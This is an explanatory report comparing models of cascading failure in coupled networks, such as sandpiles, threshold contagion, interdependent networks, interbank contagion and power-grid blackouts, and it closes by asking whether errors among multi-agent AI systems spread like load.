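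A network scored best when its own setting was low and its neighbour's was high. Turalska and Swami call this arrangement parasitic because the neighbour absorbs the excess load and does worse as a result. But under another scoring rule, which favoured both extreme settings, a network did better when its neighbour's setting was lower than its own. Under either rule, an owner can't choose the best setting without knowing the neighbour's.

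Some kinds of coupling don't help. Dandekar (2014), in *Comment on 'Self-organized cooperative criticality in coupled complex systems'*, analysed two sandpiles in which a site topples only when both piles have enough sand there. The lower of the two heights at each site behaves exactly like a single sandpile, so avalanches are as large as they would be without the coupling. The links in the two-network model protect each network by letting it pass excess sand to the other, which these piles cannot do.

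All these studies add load a little at a time. Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2017), in *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model*, object that this reveals little about sudden failures or attacks. In their model, which starts with the failure of random power lines, one network withstood the largest attack when failing lines passed about 53% of their load to the other network. Coupling also made it more common for both networks to survive and for both to collapse. Lin, Yağan and Joe-Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Coupling Strategy for Interdependent Network Systems Against Cascading Failures*, adjusted the coupling at each step of a cascade, which made the networks more robust in simulations.

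## Do other models of cascades also favour an intermediate level of connection?

Only some do. In others, an intermediate level is the most dangerous, or the safest design has no coupling at all. The two sandpiles have an optimum because a few outside links carry load away, but adding many more brings it back. Other models use different rules for how one failure leads to the next, so risk changes differently as connection increases.

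### Failing when enough neighbours have failed

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) replaces load with a threshold. Each run starts with the failure of one random node. A node then fails once a set share of its neighbours has failed, and it stays failed. The model was meant to cover fads and new technologies as well as power grids, since people often copy others when they can't judge something for themselves.

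Suppose the threshold is 0.18. If a node has five links and one neighbour fails, the share of failed neighbours is 0.20, so the node fails too. With six links the share is 0.17, so the node survives until a second neighbour fails. One failed neighbour can therefore cause only nodes with five links or fewer to fail. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable.

The branching number follows from this. A failure that reaches a vulnerable node with k links exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. As in the sandpile, the average gives more weight to nodes with more links. If P(k) is the share of nodes with k links and z is the average number of links, the branching number is

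Σ k(k − 1)P(k) / z, summed over k from 1 to 5.

Large cascades are possible when this is above one. Here are its values for networks whose links are placed at random:

| Average links per node | Branching number |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

With fewer than about one link per node, the network is split into disconnected pieces, so a failure can't spread far. With more than about six, most nodes have so many working neighbours that one failure isn't enough to make them fail. Large cascades happen between these two levels, so a moderate number of links is the worst choice. Watts found nearly the same range in simulations of 10,000 nodes.

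The two ends of this range are dangerous in different ways. At the sparse end, cascade sizes follow the same 3/2 power law as in the sandpile. At the dense end, nearly every failure dies out immediately, but a rare one reaches a cluster of vulnerable nodes. The stable nodes around the cluster then have several failed neighbours instead of one, so they fail too. In 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 links per node, Watts saw only one large cascade, which spread through the whole network. Because large cascades were so rare, someone testing that network would probably have concluded that it was safe.

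In small groups, one extra member can reverse the result. If six agents in a mesh followed this rule, each would have five links, and one wrong agent would mislead all the others. In a mesh of seven, one wrong agent would mislead nobody, but two would mislead the other five, since each of those would have a third of its neighbours wrong. More generally, *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades occur at any threshold if enough nodes fail at the start. In a team that runs on a single model, shared blind spots could easily cause that many initial failures.

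Real agents are unlikely to have the same sharp cut-off. When Watts let the threshold vary from node to node, large cascades occurred over a wider range of connectivity. Letting the number of links vary more made the network safer against random failures, because the nodes that fail easily then have few links to pass the failure on. But its hubs were much more likely than average nodes to set off a large cascade if they failed first.

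### Needing a partner in another network

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied two networks in which each node can't function without a partner in the other. For example, power stations need instructions from the computers that control them, and those computers need electricity from the stations.

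A node works only while it is connected to the main part of its own network and its partner in the other network works. When some nodes in network A fail, their partners in B fail too. This cuts other nodes in B off from its main part, so they and their partners in A also fail, and the failures continue back and forth between the networks.

The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) contrasts the result with that for an isolated network, whose main part shrinks gradually to nothing as more of its nodes fail at random. Two interdependent networks can lose their main parts all at once.

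A short calculation shows how much dependence matters. Take two random networks with an average of four links per node, in which a share q of the nodes need a partner. Random failures leave a share p of the nodes in each network intact. Let S be the share still working when the cascade ends, and let u = 1 − e^(−4S), which is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working part. Then

S = p × u × (1 − q + q × p × u).

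A working node must have survived the initial failures and still be connected, which gives p × u. The term in brackets is the chance that the node either needs no partner or has one that meets the same two conditions. The table shows how many nodes have to fail before S = 0 is the equation's only solution.

| Share of nodes that need a partner | Initial failures that destroy both networks | How the working part disappears |
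|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | Gradually |
| 25% | 67% | Gradually |
| 50% | 50% | Gradually |
| 75% | 32% | Drops from about 20% of nodes to none |
| 100% | 22% | Drops from about 31% of nodes to none |

More dependence makes the networks collapse earlier and, beyond a certain point, suddenly. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin also reported that the collapse changes from sudden to gradual as dependence falls. In the original set-up, failures start in only one network. With full dependence and four links per node, both networks collapse once about 39% of that network's nodes have failed.

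In this model, the safest share of dependent nodes is zero rather than an intermediate level, because needing a partner has no benefit. Ordinary links within each network do help, since they give nodes other ways to stay connected. Raising the number of these links per node from four to eight lets a fully dependent pair of networks survive until about 45% of the nodes in each have failed, up from 22%.

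Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wide spread in the number of links per node protects a single network against random failures but makes interdependent networks more fragile. A hub's many links don't protect it if it depends on a poorly connected node in the other network and that node fails.

The heat-pump team has both kinds of link. The writer depends on the researchers' notes and can't work without them. If the writer could also get the sales figures from a second source, the team would have more links, but the writer would depend less on the researchers.

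### Taking over a failed node's traffic

*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models a network in which a failed node's work moves to other nodes. Each pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load is the traffic between other nodes that passes through it. Its capacity is its normal load plus a margin, α. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes, and any node that now carries more than its capacity fails too.

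A ring of six nodes shows how this works. If traffic splits evenly whenever two routes are equally short, every node carries a load of 2. When one node fails, the ring becomes a chain of five nodes with loads of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. With a margin of 40%, each node can carry 2.8, so the middle three fail and the two end nodes are cut off from each other. With a margin of 60%, only the middle node fails, leaving two connected pairs. With a margin of 100%, nothing else fails.

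The main variables in this model are the margin and how unevenly the load is spread. The review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) reports that the failure of a random node causes a large cascade only when the margin is small. But Motter and Lai found that in networks with a few heavily loaded nodes, losing just one of those nodes can bring down much of the network. When many nodes fail at once, *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) found that most of the network survives if the number of failed nodes is below a threshold, and that the network disintegrates if it is above.

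Motter and Lai did not look for a best number of links, and their rule doesn't suggest a single curve relating the number of links to the size of a cascade. In a mesh of six nodes, every pair has a direct link, so losing one node reroutes nothing. In a star, losing the hub disconnects all the other nodes from each other. A ring has only one more link than a star, so counting links would miss the difference that matters most here, which is that the ring spreads its load evenly.

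### Banks that share losses

Financial networks are a closer test of whether an intermediate level of connection is best, because a loan between banks can both share out a loss and transmit it. Economists have found three different answers, depending on how a failing bank affects the others.

#### Small and large losses

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, compared networks in which banks owe each other the same total amount but divide it differently. In a ring, each bank owes everything to one other bank. In a complete network, or mesh, each bank owes an equal part to every other bank. A bank has to pay outside creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks.

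Suppose there are six banks, each of which owes the others 10 in total and has 1 to spare after paying everyone. One bank then loses 5.5. It covers 1 itself and pays its creditors 4.5 too little in total. In the complete network, its five creditors lose 0.9 each, which they can afford. In the ring, a single creditor loses the whole 4.5, covers 1, passes on 3.5 and fails. Three more banks then fail in turn before the sixth covers the last 0.5.

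If the loss is 7 instead, it exceeds the 6 that all the banks together have to spare, and every bank fails in both the complete network and the ring. Two separate groups of three do better, because the loss can't leave the group where it starts.

| Loss | Failures in the ring | Failures in two separate groups | Failures in the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

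The three economists prove that this reversal holds generally when the debts between banks are large enough. The critical loss is the number of banks times the amount each has to spare. When the loss is below this level, the complete network is the safest and the ring is the least safe, and moving from the ring towards the complete network never increases the risk. When the loss is above it, the two are equally bad, and groups with weak enough links between them are safer than either. If several banks take losses at once, the critical loss for each bank is proportionally smaller, so many small shocks can have the effect of a large one.

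Separating the groups doesn't make the loss disappear. With a loss of 7, the three banks in the affected group cover 3, and the second group stays safe because the first bank's creditors outside the network lose the other 4. The theorem covers groups with no links between them as well as groups with weak links, so it doesn't show that a few links are better than none, which is the sandpile model's distinctive claim.

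The best design therefore depends on how often large losses occur and on what the designer wants to avoid. If nine losses in ten are 5.5 and the tenth is 7, an average of 1.5 banks fail per loss in the complete network, compared with 3 in the separate groups. But all six banks fail in the complete network one time in ten, while no more than three ever fail in the separate groups.

#### A penalty that does not shrink

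The model in *Liaisons dangereuses* (Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues, 2012) does have an intermediate optimum. Each bank's financial robustness starts at 1 and moves up and down at random, and the bank defaults if its robustness reaches 0. Each bank shares its shocks with k partners, which reduces the typical size of a shock from σ to σ/√k. If this were the only effect, adding partners would always make default less likely.

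But creditors also react when a bank's robustness falls more in a quarter than is normal for that bank. They raise its interest rate or demand more collateral, which lowers its robustness by a further fixed amount, α. This feedback, which the researchers call financial acceleration, matters little when shocks are large. However, a well-diversified bank's robustness normally fluctuates only slightly, so the penalty itself looks like another abnormal fall and triggers the next penalty.

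A bank with more partners is no more likely to get a first penalty, but once it has one, it is much more likely to get another in the next quarter. With normal defined as one standard deviation, the chance of a first penalty is about 16% per quarter for every k. For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.055, one of the cases in the paper, the formula puts the chance of a further penalty at 22% with one partner, 44% with 15 and 88% with 100.

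The table gives the resulting chance of default per quarter, calculated from the paper's formulas for the same case.

| Partners | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 0.02% | 5.4% |

The best number of partners is about 15, but having 5 or 50 is only slightly worse.

An extended version of the model adds cascades, in which a bank's default also lowers the robustness of its partners. Almost all cascades brought down either fewer than 5% of the banks or more than 90%, and the chance of a large one was again lowest at an intermediate k. That chance rises at high k partly because sharing shocks makes the banks' fortunes more alike, so when one is close to default, many others are too.

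The optimum depends on the penalty shrinking more slowly than the shocks, or not at all, as the number of partners grows. If both shrank at the same rate, more partners would always be better. Battiston and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are common, such as when creditors raise the interest rate by a set amount. They found the minimum numerically for many values of σ and α but didn't prove that it always exists. They also left open whether clusters with few links between them, the arrangement that matters in the sandpile model, would do better.

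#### More partners or more dependence

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, found that an intermediate level of connection can be the worst. In their model, firms own shares in one another, and a firm whose value falls below a limit suddenly loses more, for example through legal costs or idle equipment. This loss reduces the value of the firms that own its shares, which may then fall below their own limits.

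The paper separates two kinds of coupling. Diversification is the number of other firms a firm spreads its holdings across, while integration is how much firms depend on each other in total.

Suppose that 40% of each firm's value consists of shares in other firms, split equally among its partners, that a firm fails if it loses 4% of its value, and that a failing firm loses half its value. If firms are paired, a failure costs the partner 20% of its value, so the partner fails too, but the cascade ends there. With four partners, each failure costs a partner 5%, which is still enough to make it fail, and the network is connected well enough for the cascade to spread. With 20 partners, each failure costs a partner only 1%, so one failure causes no others. Watts's model produces much the same pattern for the same reason.

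Integration involves a different trade-off. When firms depend more on each other, one firm's failure does more damage to the rest, but a first failure is less likely because each firm depends less on its own investments. Widespread cascades are most likely at an intermediate level of integration, where firms depend on each other enough to spread a failure but still depend enough on their own investments to fail by themselves.

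Elliott and colleagues also simulated what happens as firms hold more of their shares within their own sector. Cascades within a sector became more likely, and cascades across the whole economy became less likely. When firms had few partners, less separation between sectors was enough to stop the widespread cascades. As in the sandpile, whether separation helps depends on which cascades one most wants to prevent.

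### What decides the shape of the curve

The table compares the models. "Coupling" in its third column means whichever kind of coupling the model varies.

| Model | How a failure spreads | Risk of a large cascade as coupling increases | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sandpiles | A full node sheds load along every link | Falls, then rises, for each network | Links between the networks carry load away, then bring it back |
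| Watts | A node fails when a set share of its neighbours has failed | Rises, then falls | Links open routes, then make each failure matter less |
| Buldyrev and colleagues | A node fails if its partner fails or it loses contact with the main part of its network | Rises with dependence, falls with links inside each network | Each need is another way to fail, while each internal link is a spare |
| Motter and Lai | Traffic moves to other nodes and may overload them | No single curve | Spare capacity and the spread of load matter more than the number of links |
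| Acemoglu and colleagues, small losses | Creditors bear the loss | Falls | More creditors share the loss |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, large losses | Creditors bear the loss | High in both ring and mesh, lower in weakly linked groups | The loss is more than the banks can cover together |
| Battiston and colleagues | Partners share shocks, and creditors penalise unusual falls | Falls, then rises | Shocks shrink with more partners, but penalties don't |
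| Elliott and colleagues | A failing firm lowers the value of its owners | Rises, then falls | Links open routes, then make each failure matter less |

Much of the disagreement between models comes from how a node's number of links, k, affects the chance that one neighbour's failure makes it fail too. If the chance stays the same, as it roughly does for a disease, each link adds another chance of failure, so the branching number rises with k. In the sandpile the chance is 1/k, which offsets the extra links exactly, so adding links inside a single pile has almost no effect. In Watts's model with a threshold of 0.18, the chance is 1 for nodes with up to five links and 0 for nodes with six or more, so the branching number rises at first and then falls as links are added.

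Sharing a burden has limits too, because it works only while the network as a whole can absorb the loss, as the six banks can when the loss is 5.5. An intermediate level of connection is best only if most of the benefit comes from the first few links and the harm keeps growing as more are added. Battiston's banks get most of their protection from the first five partners, while the penalties become more persistent with every partner they add.

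The same three links can therefore make an agent safer or less safe, depending on how it uses them. Suppose each input has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. An agent with one input goes wrong 10% of the time. With three inputs, it goes wrong 27% of the time if it needs all three to be correct or believes any false claim it reads, 2.8% if it follows the majority, and 0.1% if one correct input is enough to put it right.

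## What do power grid models and real blackouts show about interconnection?

Power grids are a natural place to check the sandpile result, because engineers have spent decades deciding how closely to connect them. Models with more realistic physics don't reproduce the sandpile's curve, although in one of them there is a best size for a grid. In real blackouts, links between regions have spread failures, but they have also kept neighbouring regions supplied and helped restart grids that had lost power.

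### How a blackout spreads

Operators decide how much each power station generates, but they can't choose which lines the electricity takes. It divides among all the available routes, and those with the least electrical resistance carry the most. (In an alternating-current grid, the quantity that matters most is reactance, which works in a similar way.)

Suppose three identical lines bring 90 MW to a city. Each carries 30 MW and can safely carry up to 40. If one line touches a tree, a protective switch disconnects ("trips") it, and the other two carry 45 MW each. When one of these overheats and trips, the last line carries all 90 MW, so it trips too and the city loses power.

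Adding a line can reduce how much power a grid can carry, because operators can't choose the route the power takes. Suppose operators have a line that can carry 100 MW and add a parallel line with the same reactance but a limit of 40 MW. Power divides equally between them, so the new line reaches its limit when the pair carries 80 MW, which is less than the original line could carry alone.

In a cascading blackout, the next line to fail may be far from the last one. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that many consecutive outages in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart.

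Line failures can also upset the balance between supply and demand. The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the grid's frequency is normally 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. If a region loses too much generation, or the lines that supply it, its generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic switches then cut off some customers to protect the rest, which engineers call load shedding. If the frequency still falls too far, generators disconnect as well and the shortage gets worse. Voltage problems are more local because voltage varies from place to place. Equipment disconnects if the voltage around it is too high or too low.

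In a sandpile model, nodes shed load only to their neighbours. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) shows how this rule can send load to the wrong nodes. When node 2 of a small example network fails, the rule passes its load to nodes 1 and 3. In an electrical network, the power moves to a route through nodes 5 and 6, and node 3 carries nothing.

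A toppled node also goes straight back into service with room for more sand, while a tripped line usually stays out, so the grid gets weaker as a cascade continues. Sand can stay on a node indefinitely, which is why a neighbouring sandpile can act as a reservoir. Grids store little electricity, so a neighbouring grid can help with a shortage only if it has power to spare at that moment.

### How well a map of the grid predicts a blackout

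Hines and colleagues tested whether the pattern of links alone can predict how bad a blackout will be. They used data on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes, and removed up to ten nodes at a time. They chose the nodes at random or by a property such as the number of links or the amount of power passing through.

For each set of failures, the researchers used only a map of the grid to calculate the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach. They then simulated the blackout with a model that recalculates the flow of power after every failure. The correlation between the two results was 0.477, so the map-based measure accounted for about 23% of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.21. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of the generators on the map led to very large blackouts in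 the simulation.

The amount of power a node carried was a better guide to how much demand its removal would black out. Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy.

Models that use a grid's links but not the physics of power flow do better at comparing whole designs. Korkali and colleagues tried a version of Watts's threshold model and a power-flow model on five networks of 2,383 nodes, including the Polish grid. Both models ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with a network with hubs the most robust and the Polish grid and a square lattice the most fragile. The sandpile simulations of two American grids, which used real links but moved load by the sandpile's rule, may therefore be right about the general direction of an effect, but they are much less reliable on how many connections those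 grids should have.

### Does a grid have a best size?

*Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) compared large grids with groups of small, unconnected grids that had the same total number of nodes, for example one grid of 1,600 nodes with 16 grids of 100.

In their simulations, demand grows by 0.005% a day, just under 2% a year, with random fluctuations. Each day, every line has a 0.025% chance of failing by accident. After a failure, the model adjusts generation to supply as many customers as possible. Any line that reaches its limit trips with a fixed probability, and the calculation repeats until no more lines trip. The model then upgrades the lines involved in a blackout. Growing demand and repeated upgrades together keep the grid near its limits, much as arriving and vanishing grains do for a sandpile.

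The large grids had fewer blackouts because a place that ran short could draw on more power stations by more routes. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both designs. But blackout sizes in the 1,600-node grid followed a power law, so huge blackouts were far more common there than in the separate grids, which had very few huge blackouts and more medium-sized ones.

The large grid loses less power in total because it has fewer blackouts of the same average size. Carreras and colleagues find a best grid size because they assume that a blackout twice as large also lasts twice as long, which makes its cost proportional to the square of its size. Losing 80% of demand therefore costs 64 times as much as losing 10%, rather than eight times.

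The researchers then divided the risk of each connected grid by the risk of the same number of nodes in separate small grids. The table shows the grid size at which connection helped most.

| Chance that an overloaded line trips | Best number of nodes |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. The best size was about the same when the small grids in the comparison had 100 nodes as when they had more.

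A grid larger than the best size can still be safer than separate grids. When 3.7% of overloaded lines tripped, the connected grid was safer than separate 100-node grids up to about 1,000 nodes, three times the best size.

This optimum is for the number of nodes that share a grid, not the number of links between groups. Every simulation used either full connection or none. Carreras and colleagues suggest that tightly linked regions with weak links between them might combine the advantages of both. That would be close to the sandpile result, but they didn't test it.

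### Connecting a grid to a communication network

Korkali and colleagues varied the number of links between a power grid and a communication network whose own links mostly followed the power lines. A share q of the grid's 2,383 nodes were connected to the communication network. Through these connections, a control centre could measure the flow of power and order generators and customers to cut back. Once every simulated minute, it tried to relieve overloaded lines while shedding as little load as possible.

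The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each level of coupling, each starting with the failure of a random 5% of nodes. For the versions with a control centre, they measured how often the grid could still supply at least half of its demand. They also ran a version of Buldyrev's model, which has no power flows or control centre, and measured how often more than half of the nodes stayed connected.

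| Version | How failures cross between the networks | Robustness as q rises |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | They don't, because communication nodes have perfect backup power | Rises |
| Intermediate | A communication node may fail if its power node loses load, and the control centre then loses contact | Rises |
| Vulnerable | A failure in either network immediately causes one in the other | Falls |
| Buldyrev | A failure in either network can disconnect parts of the other | Falls |

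The best level of coupling was always either none or full. Korkali and colleagues contrast this with the sandpile model, where an intermediate level was best, but the two results are compatible. The sandpile model has an intermediate optimum because a connected network can take on excess load but can also send it back later. A communication network can't do either with a power grid's load.

The experiment is more informative about what makes a link useful. The control centre could send the same commands in the Intermediate and Vulnerable versions, but the two differed in what a power node did when it lost contact. In the Intermediate version, the node kept running without remote control, so each extra connection did more good than harm. In the Vulnerable version, it shut down, which Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic because grid operators fit backup batteries to prevent it.

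### The northeastern blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for up to two days, according to AIP Publishing's *Right-Sizing the Grid Could Reduce Blackout Risk* (2014). The final report of a joint US-Canadian task force traced the start to northern Ohio. Three major lines there sagged into trees and tripped within about 40 minutes of one another, although they were carrying only about 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated limits. The local company's alarm software had failed, and its operators didn't realise how weak the grid had become.

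Power moved to smaller lines, which tripped too. Shortly after 4 pm another major line failed, and power surged along much longer routes to the remaining customers. The cascade then spread across eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes.

This failure spread through links to cities that had no problem of their own, but the task force also credited strong links with helping to stop it. Dense, high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed the surges. Other areas, including most of New England, kept their power because their lines to the failing region tripped and left them with enough generation. Québec also kept its power. Its links to its neighbours use direct current, which lets grids exchange electricity without their generators having to turn in step.

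### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid. In 2021, a few direct-current links with a total capacity of about 1,220 MW connected it to the eastern US grid and to Mexico. When extreme cold froze power stations and gas equipment that February, the grid operator had to cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand. Even at full capacity, the links could have supplied only about 6% of that. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days.

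The storm also hit the grids north and east of Texas. According to the joint report by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards, these grids could import power from regions further east, where the weather was milder. Their two operators cut off at most about 2,700 MW and 700 MW of demand.

This comparison is good evidence that more links would have helped Texas, but it probably overstates how much, because the neighbours didn't lose the same share of their generation and had little to spare at the worst moments. The event was also mostly a shortage with a common cause rather than a cascade, although there was some feedback, because some of the customers that operators cut off turned out to be gas facilities that supplied power stations.

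Isolation did have the advantage of protecting neighboring grids. The frequency in Texas fell so far that, had it stayed there for about five more minutes, generators could have started to disconnect automatically and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. The links to neighboring grids used direct current, so the generators there didn't slow down with those in Texas.

### Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

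On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the continent's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage.

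About half an hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate, first within the Iberian Peninsula and then between the peninsula and eastern Europe. Operators reconnected 10 or 11 lines inside Spain (Bialek counts 10, and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts 11) and reduced exports to France. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose because the lines were carrying less power. Both measures contributed to the rise, even though reconnecting lines tightened the coupling inside Spain and reducing exports loosened the coupling with France.

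The timeline of the French link comes from *Foire aux questions* (2025) by RTE, the French grid operator, and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report.

| Time | Link between Spain and France |
|---|---|
| Before noon | Spain exports 2,300 MW |
| 12:07 | Exports fall to 1,500 MW, at Spain's request |
| 12:12 | Spain asks for a fixed flow on the direct-current line, which carries 1,000 MW to France, with 500 MW on the alternating-current lines |
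| 12:21 | A further cut stops the flow on the alternating-current lines |
| 12:32 to 12:33 | Spanish power stations trip, and power on the alternating-current lines turns towards Spain |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line stops exporting |
| 12:43 | One line from France is live again |

The voltage was still within limits at 12:32. But many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When high voltage made a plant disconnect, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Groups of plants producing 355, 727 and 928 MW disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18. Including smaller losses, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation.

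As the frequency fell, automatic switches in Spain and Portugal cut off customers. This is the normal response to a power shortage, but Bialek notes that it again reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Spain's grid failed partly because its lines were carrying too little power, whereas in a sandpile model losing load can only help.

During the collapse, the alternating-current lines between France and Spain automatically carried power into Spain, while the direct-current line kept exporting it to France because operators had fixed that line's flow to damp the oscillations. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that the fixed setting didn't reduce the support Spain received from Europe.

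The alternating-current lines disconnected because Spain's generators had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. In France, only a few power stations shut down, including a nuclear reactor, and some customers lost power for less than 20 minutes. Portugal had no voltage problem of its own, and none of its power stations had disconnected by 12:33:18, but it lost power along with Spain seconds later.

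*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) reports that the frequency disturbance reached the whole continental grid, while the voltage problems stayed largely in Iberia. A single link can therefore pass on one kind of failure and not another.

A stronger link might not have changed much. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, told Reuters that doubling the link's capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, as The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported. The expert panel's simulations instead pointed to a lack of reactive-power reserves. Red Eléctrica says the link was crucial to the recovery and wants it strengthened. Both can be right about the recovery, because Spain needed the link but its capacity probably didn't hold up the restart. RTE raised its supply to Spain in steps, up to 2,000 MW in the evening, less than the link had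 carried in the other direction that morning.

### Comparing the three blackouts

| Blackout | Main links to neighbours | How the links did harm | How the links helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 2003 | Alternating current across a large region | Spread the cascade over eight states and Ontario | Strong networks at the edge absorbed surges |
| Texas, 2021 | A few direct-current links | Were too small to relieve the shortage | Kept the neighbours' frequency separate |
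| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Alternating and direct current to France, alternating current between Spain and Portugal | Brought down Portugal | Supported Spain briefly, then helped it restart |

These three blackouts are poor evidence for a safe middle level between weak and strong links. One started with trees and faulty software, one with extreme cold, and one with high voltage, and those differences could easily outweigh any effect of the number of links. Three cases are also too few to show a trend, because almost any curve would fit them.

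Choosing cases because they were blackouts biases the record toward failures of links, since nobody writes an official report on an ordinary day when imports prevent a shortage. The Texas comparison partly avoids this by including neighbours that did better in the same storm. Estimating a risk curve would require many years of data from grids that differ in their links and little else, and only simulations can provide that.

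The cases are better evidence about mechanisms. They show that a link can both help and harm a grid within the same minute. Its effect depends on whether the neighbour has spare power, what kind of disturbance can cross the link, and whether the link can disconnect in time.

### Connected in normal times, separate under stress

Grid operators can change how connected their networks are as conditions change. RTE, the French grid operator, compares the protection on its border with Spain to a drawbridge. Power flows freely in normal times, and switches cut the lines when generators on the two sides fall out of step. Similar protection can divide the French grid into 32 zones.

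Splitting a grid protects the healthy part but leaves the other part to keep running on its own. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how grid failures affect internet facilities, compares three occasions when the European grid split. In 2006 it broke into three islands, all of which kept power after shedding some load. Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 both blacked out after they separated. Spain had already lost too much generation by the time its links to France disconnected. An earlier split inside the peninsula might have saved some areas, but Red Eléctrica says the defence systems on its transmission grid can't isolate an incident of this kind.

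Planners can check in advance whether a region could run on its own. *Planning-Stage Assessment of Battery-Supported Regional Islanding* (2026) models South Australia with every power line across its border removed, then tests whether the power stations and batteries inside can meet demand without overloading the internal lines.

Permanently weak links are a simpler way to contain disturbances, but they sacrifice some reliability. *Long-range Response in AC Electricity Grids* (2015) describes an extreme case in which two regions share only one node. A change in power flow in one region then has no alternative route through the other, so it doesn't spread. But if the shared node fails, the regions are disconnected from each other. This violates the standard design rule that a grid must keep working after losing any one component.

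*Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events* (2019) recommends splitting the grid into few islands when planners expect damage in one place and more when they expect a coordinated attack in several. Operators would adjust generation and shed load until each island could supply itself, then disconnect the lines between them. They would also look for a split that needs few switching operations, since each one takes time and can go wrong.

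Cutting links can increase losses even when the disconnected parts of a grid can supply themselves. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) simulated solar storms, which drive unwanted currents through power lines. Isolating one to three substations increased the estimated economic losses in some scenarios, probably because the currents moved to other parts of the grid.

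If the switches work well, they weaken the case for a fixed optimum like the one in the sandpile model. A link that closes in time can carry load away without bringing it back, so a designer should be able to use more links in normal conditions. Lin, Yağan and Joe-Wong's simulations, in which networks became more robust when the coupling changed during a cascade, are consistent with this.

The switches need to be automatic, though. At 12:32 on the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain still had reserve equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand and ran out of time. The islands also need a way to keep running on their own, and so would a team of AI agents if a switch isolated one of them.

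The switches also have to allow the links to be reconnected. After the collapse, Spanish operators tried to restart several regions from their own power stations. Power Magazine lists failed attempts in six regions, from Galicia to Andalusia, which all had to wait for power from their neighbours.

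## Do errors among AI agents spread the way load does?

Errors among AI agents mostly don't spread the way load does. A toppling node in a sandpile loses its grains, and a tripped power line stops carrying power, but an agent that sends out a false claim keeps it, and every recipient gets a copy. Tasks and requests behave more like load because they can move from one agent or server to another, and they have caused overloads that resemble those in power grids much more closely than the spread of errors does.

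### Passing on a claim relieves nobody

Errors can multiply as they spread, unlike load. If the heat-pump researcher sends the wrong sales figure to three other agents, four agents have it instead of one. When a sandpile topples, grains move but none are added, so the total load does not increase.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models this copying. In each round, an agent reads everything its neighbours wrote in the previous round. The chance that it adopts a neighbour's claim depends on the neighbour's confidence, how much the two disagree and how influential the link is, but not on how many other agents receive the same claim.

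The first few links between two sandpiles reduce topplings within each pile, but links between groups of agents don't have this benefit when agents copy their output. A sandpile node with an outside link sends one of its four grains to the other pile, so it causes fewer topplings in its own. Suppose each agent sends its output to three others in its own module and, with probability p, to one agent in another module. If each recipient adopts an error 30% of the time regardless of the outside link, that link exposes one more agent to the error without lowering the risk to the other three.

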